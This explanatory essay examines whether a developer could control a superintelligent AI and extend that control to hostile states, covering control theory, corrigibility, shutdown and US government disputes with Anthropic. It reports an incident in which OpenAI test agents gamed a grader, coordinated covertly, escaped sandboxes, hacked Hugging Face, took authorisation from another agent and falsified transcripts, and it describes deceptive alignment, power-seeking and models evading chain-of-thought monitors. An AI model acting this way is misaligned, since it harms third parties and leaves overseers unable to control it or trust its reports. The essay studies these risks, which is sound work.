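# Who would control a superintelligent AI, and could one developer's control extend to hostile states?

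## What it means to control a superintelligent AI and to extend that control

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds people in nearly every kind of intellectual work, from mathematics to military planning. Several leading companies say they aim to build one. If one succeeds, someone will have to be able to direct the system, and governments hostile to that company's own government may want to use it, steal it or build another. The question of control therefore covers both what a developer (a company or state body that trains the most capable AI models) can do with its own system and what it can do about governments over which it has no authority.

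Definitions of superintelligence vary. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, defines it as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues) also records a stronger usage, in which the system surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity. The difference matters for control because a large staff with good tools might be able to monitor a system that outthinks any single engineer, but it is hard to see who could monitor one that outthinks everybody together. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal notes that many leaders of AI companies think superintelligence could arrive within three to five years if present trends hold. He adds that it "is not a given" and that other researchers are more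 sceptical.

On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to *What's In A Name?* (2026), a note on the order by the law firm Arnold & Porter, the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one for now, and only Congress can change the statutory definition. So a fairly modest program can count as super intelligence in a federal document, but worries about control concern the older, much stronger sense of the word.

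A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and whoever holds them can run the model and change it without asking the company that made it. Developers of "open-weight" models publish the weights for anyone to download, while other developers keep the weights on their own computers and sell access. A rival who cannot get the weights can try distillation, which means training one model on another's answers so that it picks up some of that model's abilities. According to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), three American security agencies accused Chinese developers in September 2026 of doing this on an "aggressive, malicious" scale. China's Commerce Ministry called the charge groundless and said distillation is common practice in the industry.

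Safeguards are measures that stop a model from being misused or from acting against instructions. Some are built into the model, such as training that makes it refuse to help with a weapon. Others work outside it, such as filters, logs and checks on who holds an account. On the day of the renaming order, Trump and leaders of American technology companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord promising internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, the news agency IANS reported. The accord is voluntary, and no Chinese developer signed it.

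### Technical and political control

"Control" can mean two things. Technical control is the ability of those in charge to understand, direct, correct and stop an AI system. Political control is the power to decide what a technically controlled system is told to do.

Whether an AI system obeys its operator is a separate question from whether the operator has good intentions. A dictator could have a system that understands and obeys every order, including orders to read every citizen's messages and draw up arrest lists. An engineer inspecting it would find no fault, and better engineering would only make the dictator more dangerous. A company with decent intentions, a careful board and every legal permit could ask its system to look for a cancer drug, and the system could start acquiring computers for some purpose of its own, then lock out the engineers when they try to shut it down. Better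 motives would not help the company regain control.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, offer a framework that helps to keep the two apart. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they separate the "entity" that sets the goals from the "system" it uses to reach them. An entity in control needs four things:

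- It can set goals and change them later.
- Its system has a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening.
- The system has enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way.
- The goals of the system's parts fit the goals of the whole.

The dictator has all four, and the objection is to who the entity is. The company has lost its power to intervene, and its system's goals no longer fit its own. Chin and colleagues also point out that control is always relative to somebody, so one group can have it in the very situation where another has lost it. The dictator's subjects would agree. (Their definition reaches well beyond AI. They argue that people can lose their grip on things they care about, such as courts or the food supply, without any AI gaining control of anything.)

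Alignment means making an AI system's aims match those its developers intend. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, also allows for alignment with users, particular communities or society as a whole. Alignment is different from control, although people often treat them as the same. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a system perfectly aligned with its developer stays controllable, but strong enough safety measures might also keep an unaligned system under control. Researchers disagree about whether such measures could ever be strong enough for a very capable system.

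The same paper notes that alignment with the developer can leave users with less control, because the system will refuse some of their requests. Such refusals annoy ordinary customers, but a developer trying to restrain a hostile government that uses its model would want them.

### Who counts as a hostile state

Here, a hostile state is one that the developer's own government treats as an adversary. The United States keeps a formal list in its federal regulations. eCFR's *Determination of foreign adversaries* names China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro. The government lists those it finds have engaged in a long-term pattern, or serious instances, of conduct significantly adverse to American national security or to the safety of Americans. The list reflects the government's judgment at a given date, and the responsible Secretary can revise it without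 notice or public comment. It applies only to one executive order and the rules made under it.

Beijing sees American AI developers as part of the adversary. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay warning that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world. KPBS reported that China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned the next day about AI in the hands of "hostile forces". Chen cited the abilities of Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems and wrote that "certain nations and organizations" could now find software flaws at scale and carry out complex hacking. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) had already described private Chinese fears about a powerful American model that China cannot access.

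The distrust extends beyond officials. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, who does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply the most advanced AI to everyone. Liu compares Anthropic's control of such AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. This is one employee's opinion, which DeepSeek has not endorsed, but Zhang found the reaction on Chinese technology forums overwhelmingly supportive. Anyone who proposes to extend an American company's control to China would have to deal with people there who see that company as the threat.

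### Five routes to a hostile state

Suppose Dunmore, a fictional company in a democracy, has built a superintelligence and can control it. Dunmore's government lists Sarvia, a fictional dictatorship, as an adversary. Dunmore's control might extend to Sarvia in five ways, and which of them are possible depends largely on where Sarvia gets its AI.

**Rules for users.** If Sarvian ministries rent the system over the internet, Dunmore sets the terms. The model runs on Dunmore's computers, so the company can block a request for help making a nerve agent, read the logs or close the account. Dunmore has this control only while Sarvia remains a customer.

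**Safeguards that persist in copies.** Sarvian spies might steal the weights instead. The copy would not include the logs and account checks in Dunmore's data centre, so its only safeguards would be the refusals trained into the model. Dunmore's limits would still apply inside a Sarvian military base if those refusals held against engineers who have the weights and can retrain them. Otherwise, Sarvia would have a superintelligence limited only by the rules Sarvia chose for it.

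**Methods the rival adopts.** Sarvia could also train a system itself. Dunmore might then share its techniques for keeping such a system obedient, and Sarvia's engineers might well use them, since they too would want to keep control of their system. They would gain technical control, but the dictatorship would still give the orders and could be more confident that the system would follow them.

**Superior power.** Dunmore's government could use the system to halt Sarvia's programme by threat or force, without Sarvia's consent, if the government's superiority were great enough. Writers call superiority over all others a decisive strategic advantage. But the government would then hold the control, and Dunmore might have little say in how the government used it.

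The two governments could make a **verified agreement**, in which they set limits and check each other's compliance. Sarvia might accept inspectors in its data centres in exchange for inspectors in Dunmore's. Each side would give up some freedom of action, but they wouldn't have to like each other. They might, for example, agree on pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up.

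These routes can conflict. A government preparing to use the fourth route will have trouble persuading anyone to take the fifth. In his September essay, Amodei argued that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", but also called for continued limits on selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, to preserve the American lead (the time a rival needs to reach the leader's present capability). Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, quoted by KPBS, asked what cooperation on safety would look like to Beijing while Washington restricted its access to computing power.

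### The argument in three premises

The hope that a single developer's success could make superintelligence safe everywhere comes down to an argument like this:

1. The developer can control its system.
2. The people who direct the system are fit to be trusted with it.
3. For every hostile state that could have such a system, at least one of the routes works.

Therefore, superintelligence would be under acceptable control everywhere.

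If the first premise is false and Dunmore cannot control its own system, it has very little control to extend. The system may ignore Dunmore's rules for users, and the control methods Dunmore gives Sarvia will fail. Two governments could still agree not to build superintelligence at all, because neither would need to know how to control one.

Because of the second premise, the argument does not defend the dictator. If the people who direct Dunmore's system are the problem, extending their control abroad by any route makes the problem worse. Amadori and colleagues warn of "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligence overthrows the existing political or military authority, perhaps through a backdoor that one engineer planted. The premise also applies to Sarvia's rulers, who would direct a superintelligence too if Sarvia adopted Dunmore's methods. Unless they can be trusted with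 it, something else has to restrain them.

The third premise is needed because control at home does not protect anyone from a Sarvian system that escapes its makers, or from one that obeys them. The word "every" makes the premise demanding, since an arrangement with China would leave the argument incomplete if Russia or North Korea could run a stolen copy. But the premise covers only states "that could have such a system", which excludes any state with no way to build, buy or steal one. The routes to extending control can also differ from state to state.

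The word "acceptable" is a weakness in the conclusion itself. Liu would not accept a world in which Anthropic was in control, however well it behaved. If only the developer's side finds an outcome acceptable, the other side has a reason to resist it. Even if a premise is false, the conclusion may still come true another way. For example, Sarvia might learn to control its own system without Dunmore's help and have its own reasons to use it with restraint.

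### Dominance, escape or an ordinary technology

How much of this argument people believe depends heavily on what they expect superintelligence to be. Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three "doctrines". Two of the four authors work for ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence, but the categories are fair enough to be useful.

The dominance view holds that whoever builds superintelligence first wins. Once AI systems can do most AI research, each advance speeds up the next, and even a small lead keeps growing. The leader uses that lead to develop new weapons and defences, and can then shut down every other programme. Trump expressed this view when signing the renaming order: "Whoever wins super intelligence wins." People who hold it largely take for granted the first premise, that the developer can control its system, since its operators would gain nothing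 from a system they could not control. They also tend to regard superior power as the main way to extend that control to hostile states.

A second group expects superintelligence to escape everyone's control. They largely agree with the first group about the speed and the stakes, but they don't expect anyone to find a reliable way to align such a system before somebody builds it. If nobody does, the nationality of the developer hardly matters. Amadori and colleagues repeat some well-known personal estimates of the chance of catastrophe, which range from zero for the AI scientist Yann LeCun, through 50% for the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, to above 95% for the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. These are guesses, and they don't all cover the same risks. Amodei's figure of 10 to 25%, for example, includes deliberate misuse. More than 71,000 people have signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*,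 which calls for a ban on development at least until there is broad scientific consensus that it can go ahead safely. The concerns it lists range from lost jobs to extinction, and signatories need not share all of them.

The remaining outlook treats advanced AI as a powerful but ordinary technology. It may take over much human work and disrupt whole economies, but states remain separate, no country becomes able to defeat all the others, and humanity survives. Many who hold this view expect slower progress, but the view does not depend on it. Amadori and colleagues place essays by Amodei and by Sam Altman of OpenAI here, although both expect dramatic advances soon. If this outlook is right, the third premise requires much less. Export rules, trade and treaties have never given anyone complete control of a technology, but the world can tolerate incomplete control of an ordinary one.

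Many experts hold views that combine these positions. Some who expect the winner to stay in control still see a sizeable probability of disaster, and some who fear that the AI would escape control think a race between great powers makes this more likely, because competitors take fewer safety precautions. Governments may also disagree. A state that believes superintelligent AI would bring dominance might take extreme measures to stop a rival's programme, and a rival that sees AI as just another industry would regard those measures as unprovoked aggression.

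## Whether a developer could control such a system at all

Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on large-scale risks from technology, thinks the first premise is false. In *Control Inversion* (2025), he argues that a superintelligence built with today's methods would take power from its makers instead of giving it to them. He writes that the first company or country to build one "would not control or possess it for long if at all". The Future of Life Institute (2025) presented the study as a correction to the assumption that the first builder will gain unprecedented power and wealth, which is roughly the dominance view.

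Aguirre starts with what people would need in order to have meaningful control. In plain terms:

- They can understand what the system is doing (comprehensibility).
- They can change its aims (goal modification).
- It stays within the limits they set (behavioural boundaries).
- They can overrule a particular decision (decision override).
- They can switch it off in an emergency (emergency shutdown).

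An airline would expect all of this from an autopilot. Aguirre gives three arguments that nobody could have it over a superintelligence.

### A contest with something cleverer

In Aguirre's view, controlling a system means opposing it, and people would be opposing something faster, more strategic and more capable than themselves. He calls this a losing proposition, whatever constraints the system starts with.

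A system would resist its overseers' control only if it pursued something they didn't want. Theorists have some reasons to expect that it would. A system with almost any goal can pursue it better if it has more resources and nobody turns it off, so it has a reason to resist control. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), a paper on authority over far more capable agents, cites a proof by Turner and colleagues that the best strategies tend to acquire and keep power in environments with certain symmetries. It also describes "deceptive alignment", in which a model behaves well during tests and pursues other goals once it is in use. But the proof is about the best strategies in a mathematical model, and a trained system may behave quite differently.

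A developer could avoid a contest for control by building a system that accepts correction. Such a system, which researchers call corrigible, cooperates when people shut it down or change its goals, even if it has incentives to resist. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the researcher Max Harms proposes making corrigibility the system's only aim, with no moral values alongside it. Other proposals have tended to treat corrigibility as a limit on some further goal, such as making the world good. Harms thinks any such goal gives the system a reason to resist, since it can't improve the world while it is switched off. He also thinks current training works against corrigibility, because almost every training run rewards models for persisting and acquiring resources.

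If Harms's method worked, Aguirre's first argument would fail. But *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* treats it as an open question whether anyone can make a system corrigible once it is capable enough to resist. Until someone answers that question, a developer has to allow that its system might be an opponent.

### The slow chief executive

In his second argument, Aguirre accepts for the sake of argument that the system is perfectly aligned. He asks the reader to imagine a human chief executive who experiences time at one fiftieth of the company's speed. While the boss sleeps for eight hours, the staff get through 400 hours of work, or ten ordinary working weeks. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, explains that the staff mean well but can't keep waiting for somebody who is hardly ever available, so they find ways to bypass the boss and run the company themselves. Jack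 Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found this "quite persuasive".

It is persuasive about speed, but less so about how much a boss needs to do. Shareholders typically know far less about a company than its chief executive does, and they may meet only once a year, but they can still replace the board. Similarly, people might set a system's broad aims and reserve a few decisions for themselves, such as whether it may train a successor or connect to a weapons network. They would give up understanding the system and most of their power to override its decisions, but they could still change its goals and shut it down.

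This works only if the system stops and waits at the reserved decisions and the company accepts the delay. If the boss takes one day to think, the system loses fifty days of its own time. The company's investors might object to that even if an aligned system doesn't.

People still direct much of the work at OpenAI. The company says its staff set research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems (Fortune, 2026). More than half of the successful tasks that took its agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. But several of its teams had stopped holding office hours to help researchers with technical problems, because agents now did much of that work.

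### Pressure to let go

The third argument concerns the people around the system. Companies are racing each other, they save money by delegating work to AI, and a system might spread beyond the computers meant to contain it. Aguirre thinks these conditions undermine whatever controls engineers devise. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* describes part of this as "passive" loss of control, in which people hand important decisions to AI because of competition or because they trust its judgement, without any system seizing control. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) says more bluntly that control "is not taken; it is given away". A company that slows its own work cannot make its competitors slow down too.

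This is probably the best supported of the three arguments, but it does the least to prove control impossible, because companies could behave differently. Aguirre concedes that a technical path to a controlled superintelligence might exist in theory. Engineers would formally verify that the systems were safe (prove it mathematically from their design) and expand their abilities gradually. He thinks this would require a near-complete reversal of current priorities and practices. So although he calls meaningful control "essentially unattainable", he is really arguing that nobody will attain it on the present course.

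### Less than full control

Some arguments that control is impossible depend on a very strict definition of control. In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider argues from results in logic, mathematics and computer science that complete control, defined as full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements, is unattainable. By that definition, nobody has complete control over a chess program, because anyone who could predict all its moves could play as well as it does. An ordinary user can still switch the program off.

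Control also comes in degrees. *Meaningful human control* (2021), whose examples are automated cars and hiring software, lists properties that a system must have to be under such control. One is that the people responsible for the system have both the ability and the authority to control it. A system that completely lacks even one of these properties is not under meaningful control, but partly improving one still gives people more control.

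The minimum form of control over a superintelligence might be a working off switch. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, formally define a property they call shutdown instructability. Roughly, a system with this property shuts down when its overseer tells it to and doesn't manipulate the overseer into giving a different instruction. The second condition matters because a system that can talk anybody out of using the switch has no need to disable it. Carey and Everitt show that a system with this property shuts down when appropriate, preserves people's autonomy and avoids harming its user. Their result doesn't give engineers a way to check that a vast trained network has the property.

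Another approach is to limit what the system can reach, regardless of its goals. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues for compulsory approvals and restricted access to critical infrastructure. In its simulations, such checks slow the most intelligent agents disproportionately. To see why, suppose hypothetically that a mediocre agent needs 100 days to reach a dangerous goal and a brilliant one needs 10. If required approvals take 30 days, the mediocre agent can work on other parts of the task while it waits, so it still takes about 100 days. The brilliant agent has little else to do while it waits, so it takes about 40 days, and its speed advantage falls from 10 times to 2.5 times.

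That would be valuable because it would give people a month to notice. It would also meet much of what the argument about hostile states requires. To restrain Sarvia as a customer, Dunmore needs limits that hold and a reliable way to stop its system, but it doesn't need to follow the system's every thought. But an agent has to wait for approval only if it can't get around the check, and in July 2026 some of OpenAI's agents got around several checks.

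### The Hugging Face incident

The agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves, usually by operating a computer, were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can attack software. Each agent had to break into a target program through a particular weakness and bring back a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and meant to keep them apart from one another and off the internet.

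Some of the tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with each other. The agents rarely gave up. They found a way to leave each other messages on an internal service, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

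OpenAI let in three outside investigators, one from Redwood Research and two from METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents were on the message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

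The agents' motive was trivial. Many had already worked out the flags by cheating, but they expected the automatic grader to reject flags obtained in the wrong way. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, while OpenAI's account gives more weight to the search for solutions. OpenAI's version of the grader never checked how a flag was obtained, and the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

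Some of the agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task. One agent paused because its instructions did not cover Hugging Face. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and carried on. Others refused to take part, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

OpenAI ran these tests without several protections that its customers' versions have: the standing instructions, the software that reviews an agent's actions, and the classifiers that look for dangerous requests. It also wasn't running its chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. OpenAI later found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Adding ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software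 could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The sandbox was in use, but the agents found previously unknown flaws in it.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They copied some private test data into a public dataset. They also gained administrator access to a research cluster at OpenAI. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products. It quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible and paused some training. As of late August, it was still holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward).

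The outside investigation had limits. OpenAI set its scope and could remove non-public information, although METR says it disclosed any important redaction. The investigators spent six days on site and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. The agents under investigation had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, though only on a small scale.

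By Aguirre's standard, the behavioural boundaries failed badly. Emergency shutdown worked, but only after people realised on July 19 that they needed to use it. The agents remained comprehensible enough for investigators to reconstruct much of what had happened, mostly because the agents wrote down their reasoning in words. They were far short of superintelligence, and the incident doesn't show that OpenAI would have lost control with all its safeguards running. It also doesn't show that the agents wanted freedom or power for its own sake, since they were trying to pass a test.

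The fact that safeguards were missing offers only limited reassurance. A hundredfold reduction can still leave some attackers when a company launches tens of thousands of agents. Controlling a system also requires a developer to control its own organisation, and that failed too. People chose to leave the monitors off. A team at OpenAI noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but those who handled the first security response in July did not learn of the significance.

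What makes matters worse is that OpenAI was running the test partly to find out which safeguards the models would need. Bilge and Miotti (2026), in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, written for the campaign group ControlAI, point out that testing an agent means running it, so a company can't rely on tests to catch a dangerous system before it does any harm. They also say that AI companies "cannot control their AIs". This incident doesn't support so broad a claim, because OpenAI had switched off much of its control. But METR has documented dozens more cases, across all the major AI companies, of agents acting against the intentions of developers or users, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

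OpenAI has since told its staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That seems sensible for present models, but for a system that runs fifty times faster than its overseers, half an hour is equivalent to about a day. OpenAI's long-term goal is to have software shut down the activity automatically in severe cases, because people are too slow.

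### What developers say about their own progress

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes a reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company. Hubinger agreed with Coxon and put the chance of this above 10% within the next decade. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic was trying its best, but "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for ..." and the company was not clearly on track to solve it.

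Critics mentioned in the same article think such warnings are hype, meant to raise valuations and encourage rules that favour the biggest companies. That motive might explain boasts about how powerful the technology is, but it does little to explain why the head of a safety team would admit that the team has no plan.

Hubinger's longer essay, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, is less gloomy than the quotation might suggest. It compares the possible difficulty to that of the Apollo moon programme, which was enormous but achievable. Hubinger doubts that the problem is as hard as P versus NP, a famous open question in mathematics, but thinks it could be close. The essay argues that the evidence so far doesn't rule out the hard cases. *Alignment is not solved*, an essay by a more optimistic researcher, argues that the problem increasingly looks solvable, even though early models trained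 with heavy reinforcement learning often lied or cheated on tests.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, distinguishes two kinds of alignment in *An Alien Mind* (2026). Goal alignment is whether a system tries to do the task it has been given, and value alignment is whether it acts on good principles when its orders are unclear or the situation is new. Value alignment is harder to secure. Developers can reward good behaviour during training, but the lesson may not carry over to situations that training didn't cover. The Hugging Face agents followed a rule against manipulating people but ignored the spirit of other rules. Developers can also build on the decent patterns a model picks up from human writing, but heavy training on very hard tasks can teach it to distort those patterns into excuses.

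Pachocki also reports that OpenAI can rely less and less on monitoring its models' chains of thought. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, are getting better at manipulating that reasoning, and can do more without writing it down. Chain-of-thought monitoring is the safeguard that would have raised the alarm a day early in the Hugging Face case. Pachocki describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but concludes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

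Dario Amodei of Anthropic believes that people can build powerful AI safely. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he calls the belief in inevitable doom false and self-fulfilling. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that whether developers lose control of a model depends on how carefully they train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong, and not on luck. According to NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?*, he told CNN that the chance of something going wrong is "very low" on the right path but could be well above the often-quoted 10% on the wrong one.

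That is a belief about what developers could achieve, and Amodei doesn't claim they have achieved it. His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), estimates that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, so he wants developers to slow down. He and Aguirre disagree about how likely people are to control a superintelligence, but both expect a bad result if companies carry on as they are. Hubinger's statement fits either view. For now, the first premise is a hope with some research behind it, and Dunmore would be claiming something that the leading real companies don't.

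### What a rival has to fear from the leader's failures

A developer may also lose control it once had. *Who Can Say No?* reports a warning from the UN's scientific panel on AI that even if a company can prevent a critical incident now, this gives no assurance that people can keep control of more capable systems. Dunmore might be able to restrain this year's model but lose control of next year's. It could then no longer guarantee any promise it had made to Sarvia about how its systems behave.

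Sarvia's more immediate worry would be an attack by Dunmore's AI that Dunmore had neither ordered nor noticed. Hugging Face had no part in running the test that led to the attack on it. It disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI connected its own agents to the attack only on July 20. If the same thing happened to a Sarvian ministry, its engineers could trace the intruders to Dunmore before anyone there knew about the attack. Dunmore would truthfully deny having ordered it, and with the same delay, Sarvia's generals would have four days to decide whether to believe the denial.

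More capable agents could do much more damage in those four days. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months of September 2026, a similarly misaligned swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Sarvia could suffer this even if it perfectly controlled every system in its own laboratories. Sarvia and Dunmore would each depend partly on the other having turned its monitors on.

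## Who would direct the system: the company, the government or a small group

If Dunmore's engineers succeed, the company will have a superintelligence that reliably follows instructions. Dunmore's managers are the obvious people to give those instructions, but the government could use its laws, money and police to take over from them, and a few people inside either organisation might turn the system to their own purposes. The second premise, that the people who direct the system deserve to be trusted with it, has to be true of whoever ends up in charge.

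### What a company could do alone

An AI company's executives decide what to train, what the model refuses, who can buy access and when a new version goes on sale. The board can dismiss the chief executive, and the owners normally choose the board. Some developers have given people other than investors a say in that choice. A non-profit foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, and Anthropic set up a trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, to choose most of its board.

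A board may have less power in practice than it has legally. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors were leaving. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but it couldn't run the company without the staff. If AI systems had been doing the research, the staff's threat would have mattered much less, and whoever the systems obeyed might have won the dispute.

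Planned Obsolescence, a blog about advanced AI, explains how a company could also become a danger to the state. AI can already find software flaws so fast that developers need AI to fix them in time. Police, auditors and armies may come to depend on AI in the same way, because nothing else will be able to stop other people's AI. This dependence is tolerable while several companies sell systems of about equal quality, but not if the leader pulls far ahead, as the dominance view expects. For example, if the runner-up were three months behind and AI had made research twenty times faster, the gap would equal five years of progress at the old pace, and the runner-up's products might be useless as a defence against the leader's. The government would then have to buy protection from the company it might need protection from. Alternatively, the company could keep the system to itself and have it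 design weapons that threaten the army.

A government could respond by cutting off a data centre's electricity, sending police to the site or arresting the company's directors. These measures work only if the government acts before it depends on the company, so it has to know what the company has built. Theo Bearman, a researcher at the think tank IAPS, points out that companies run their most capable models internally, often long before release, and may decide never to release some of them. Keeping several companies at similar levels of capability would also help, although Planned Obsolescence warns that a closer race leaves each of them less time for alignment.

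### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

For now, governments are much stronger than AI companies, and in 2026 the American government used several of its powers against one of them.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the relationship broke down. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The company argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill people without supervision, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

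The Pentagon mainly argued that in a democracy, elected leaders and the officials who answer to them decide how the army fights, and that a commander can't be required to stop and consult a weapon's manufacturer. One official said Anthropic's leaders had suggested that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told the company on February 24 that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold "any veto power" over the department.

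Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might let an adversary sabotage military systems, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without the limits. That act lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

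Anthropic refused anyway. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed within a week. On March 2 Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote the memorandum that justified the designation. On March 4 he emailed Amodei about a draft contract and said "I think we are very close here."

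The government had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August the California court ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it, though the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. In September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon under the other statute. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the designation depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that the dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May.

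The Pentagon can currently remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors using it in defence work, but the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the court will probably agree to it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

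The courts also saw the technology differently. In California, the evidence showed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it, and could not see what officials asked it to do. Anthropic therefore had no technical means to enforce the two contractual limits. The government stopped arguing that the company could tamper with a model already in use. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the Washington court found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Both courts have a point, because a developer gives up most of its power over a copy when it hands it over but still decides what the next model will refuse.

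Anthropic kept its own model out of two uses, which hurt the company considerably, but it couldn't stop the Pentagon from using AI in those ways. OpenAI had a deal with the department within about a day. If Dunmore had the world's only superintelligence, its government would have no other supplier, so Dunmore's refusal would matter much more. The government would also have far more reason to use a law like the Defense Production Act.

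### Permission to release a model

The second confrontation was over who could use a model at all. On June 2, Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models the framework covered, using a classified test of their hacking ability. The order states that its section on the framework does not authorise compulsory licensing. It also leaves the gap that Bearman worried about, because the 30 days count back from a release and a company may never plan to release its model.

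Ten days later, at 5:21 pm on June 12, the Commerce Department instead used its power over exports to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. Researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way round Fable's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method had exposed only minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. An unnamed White House official called the export controls "a last resort after begging them for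 hours to work with us".

Fable came back on July 1, after the two sides negotiated in private. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Only approved American organisations could use Mythos. Bove (2026) reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, described the work as ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, by which he meant the government's aims rather than the developer's.

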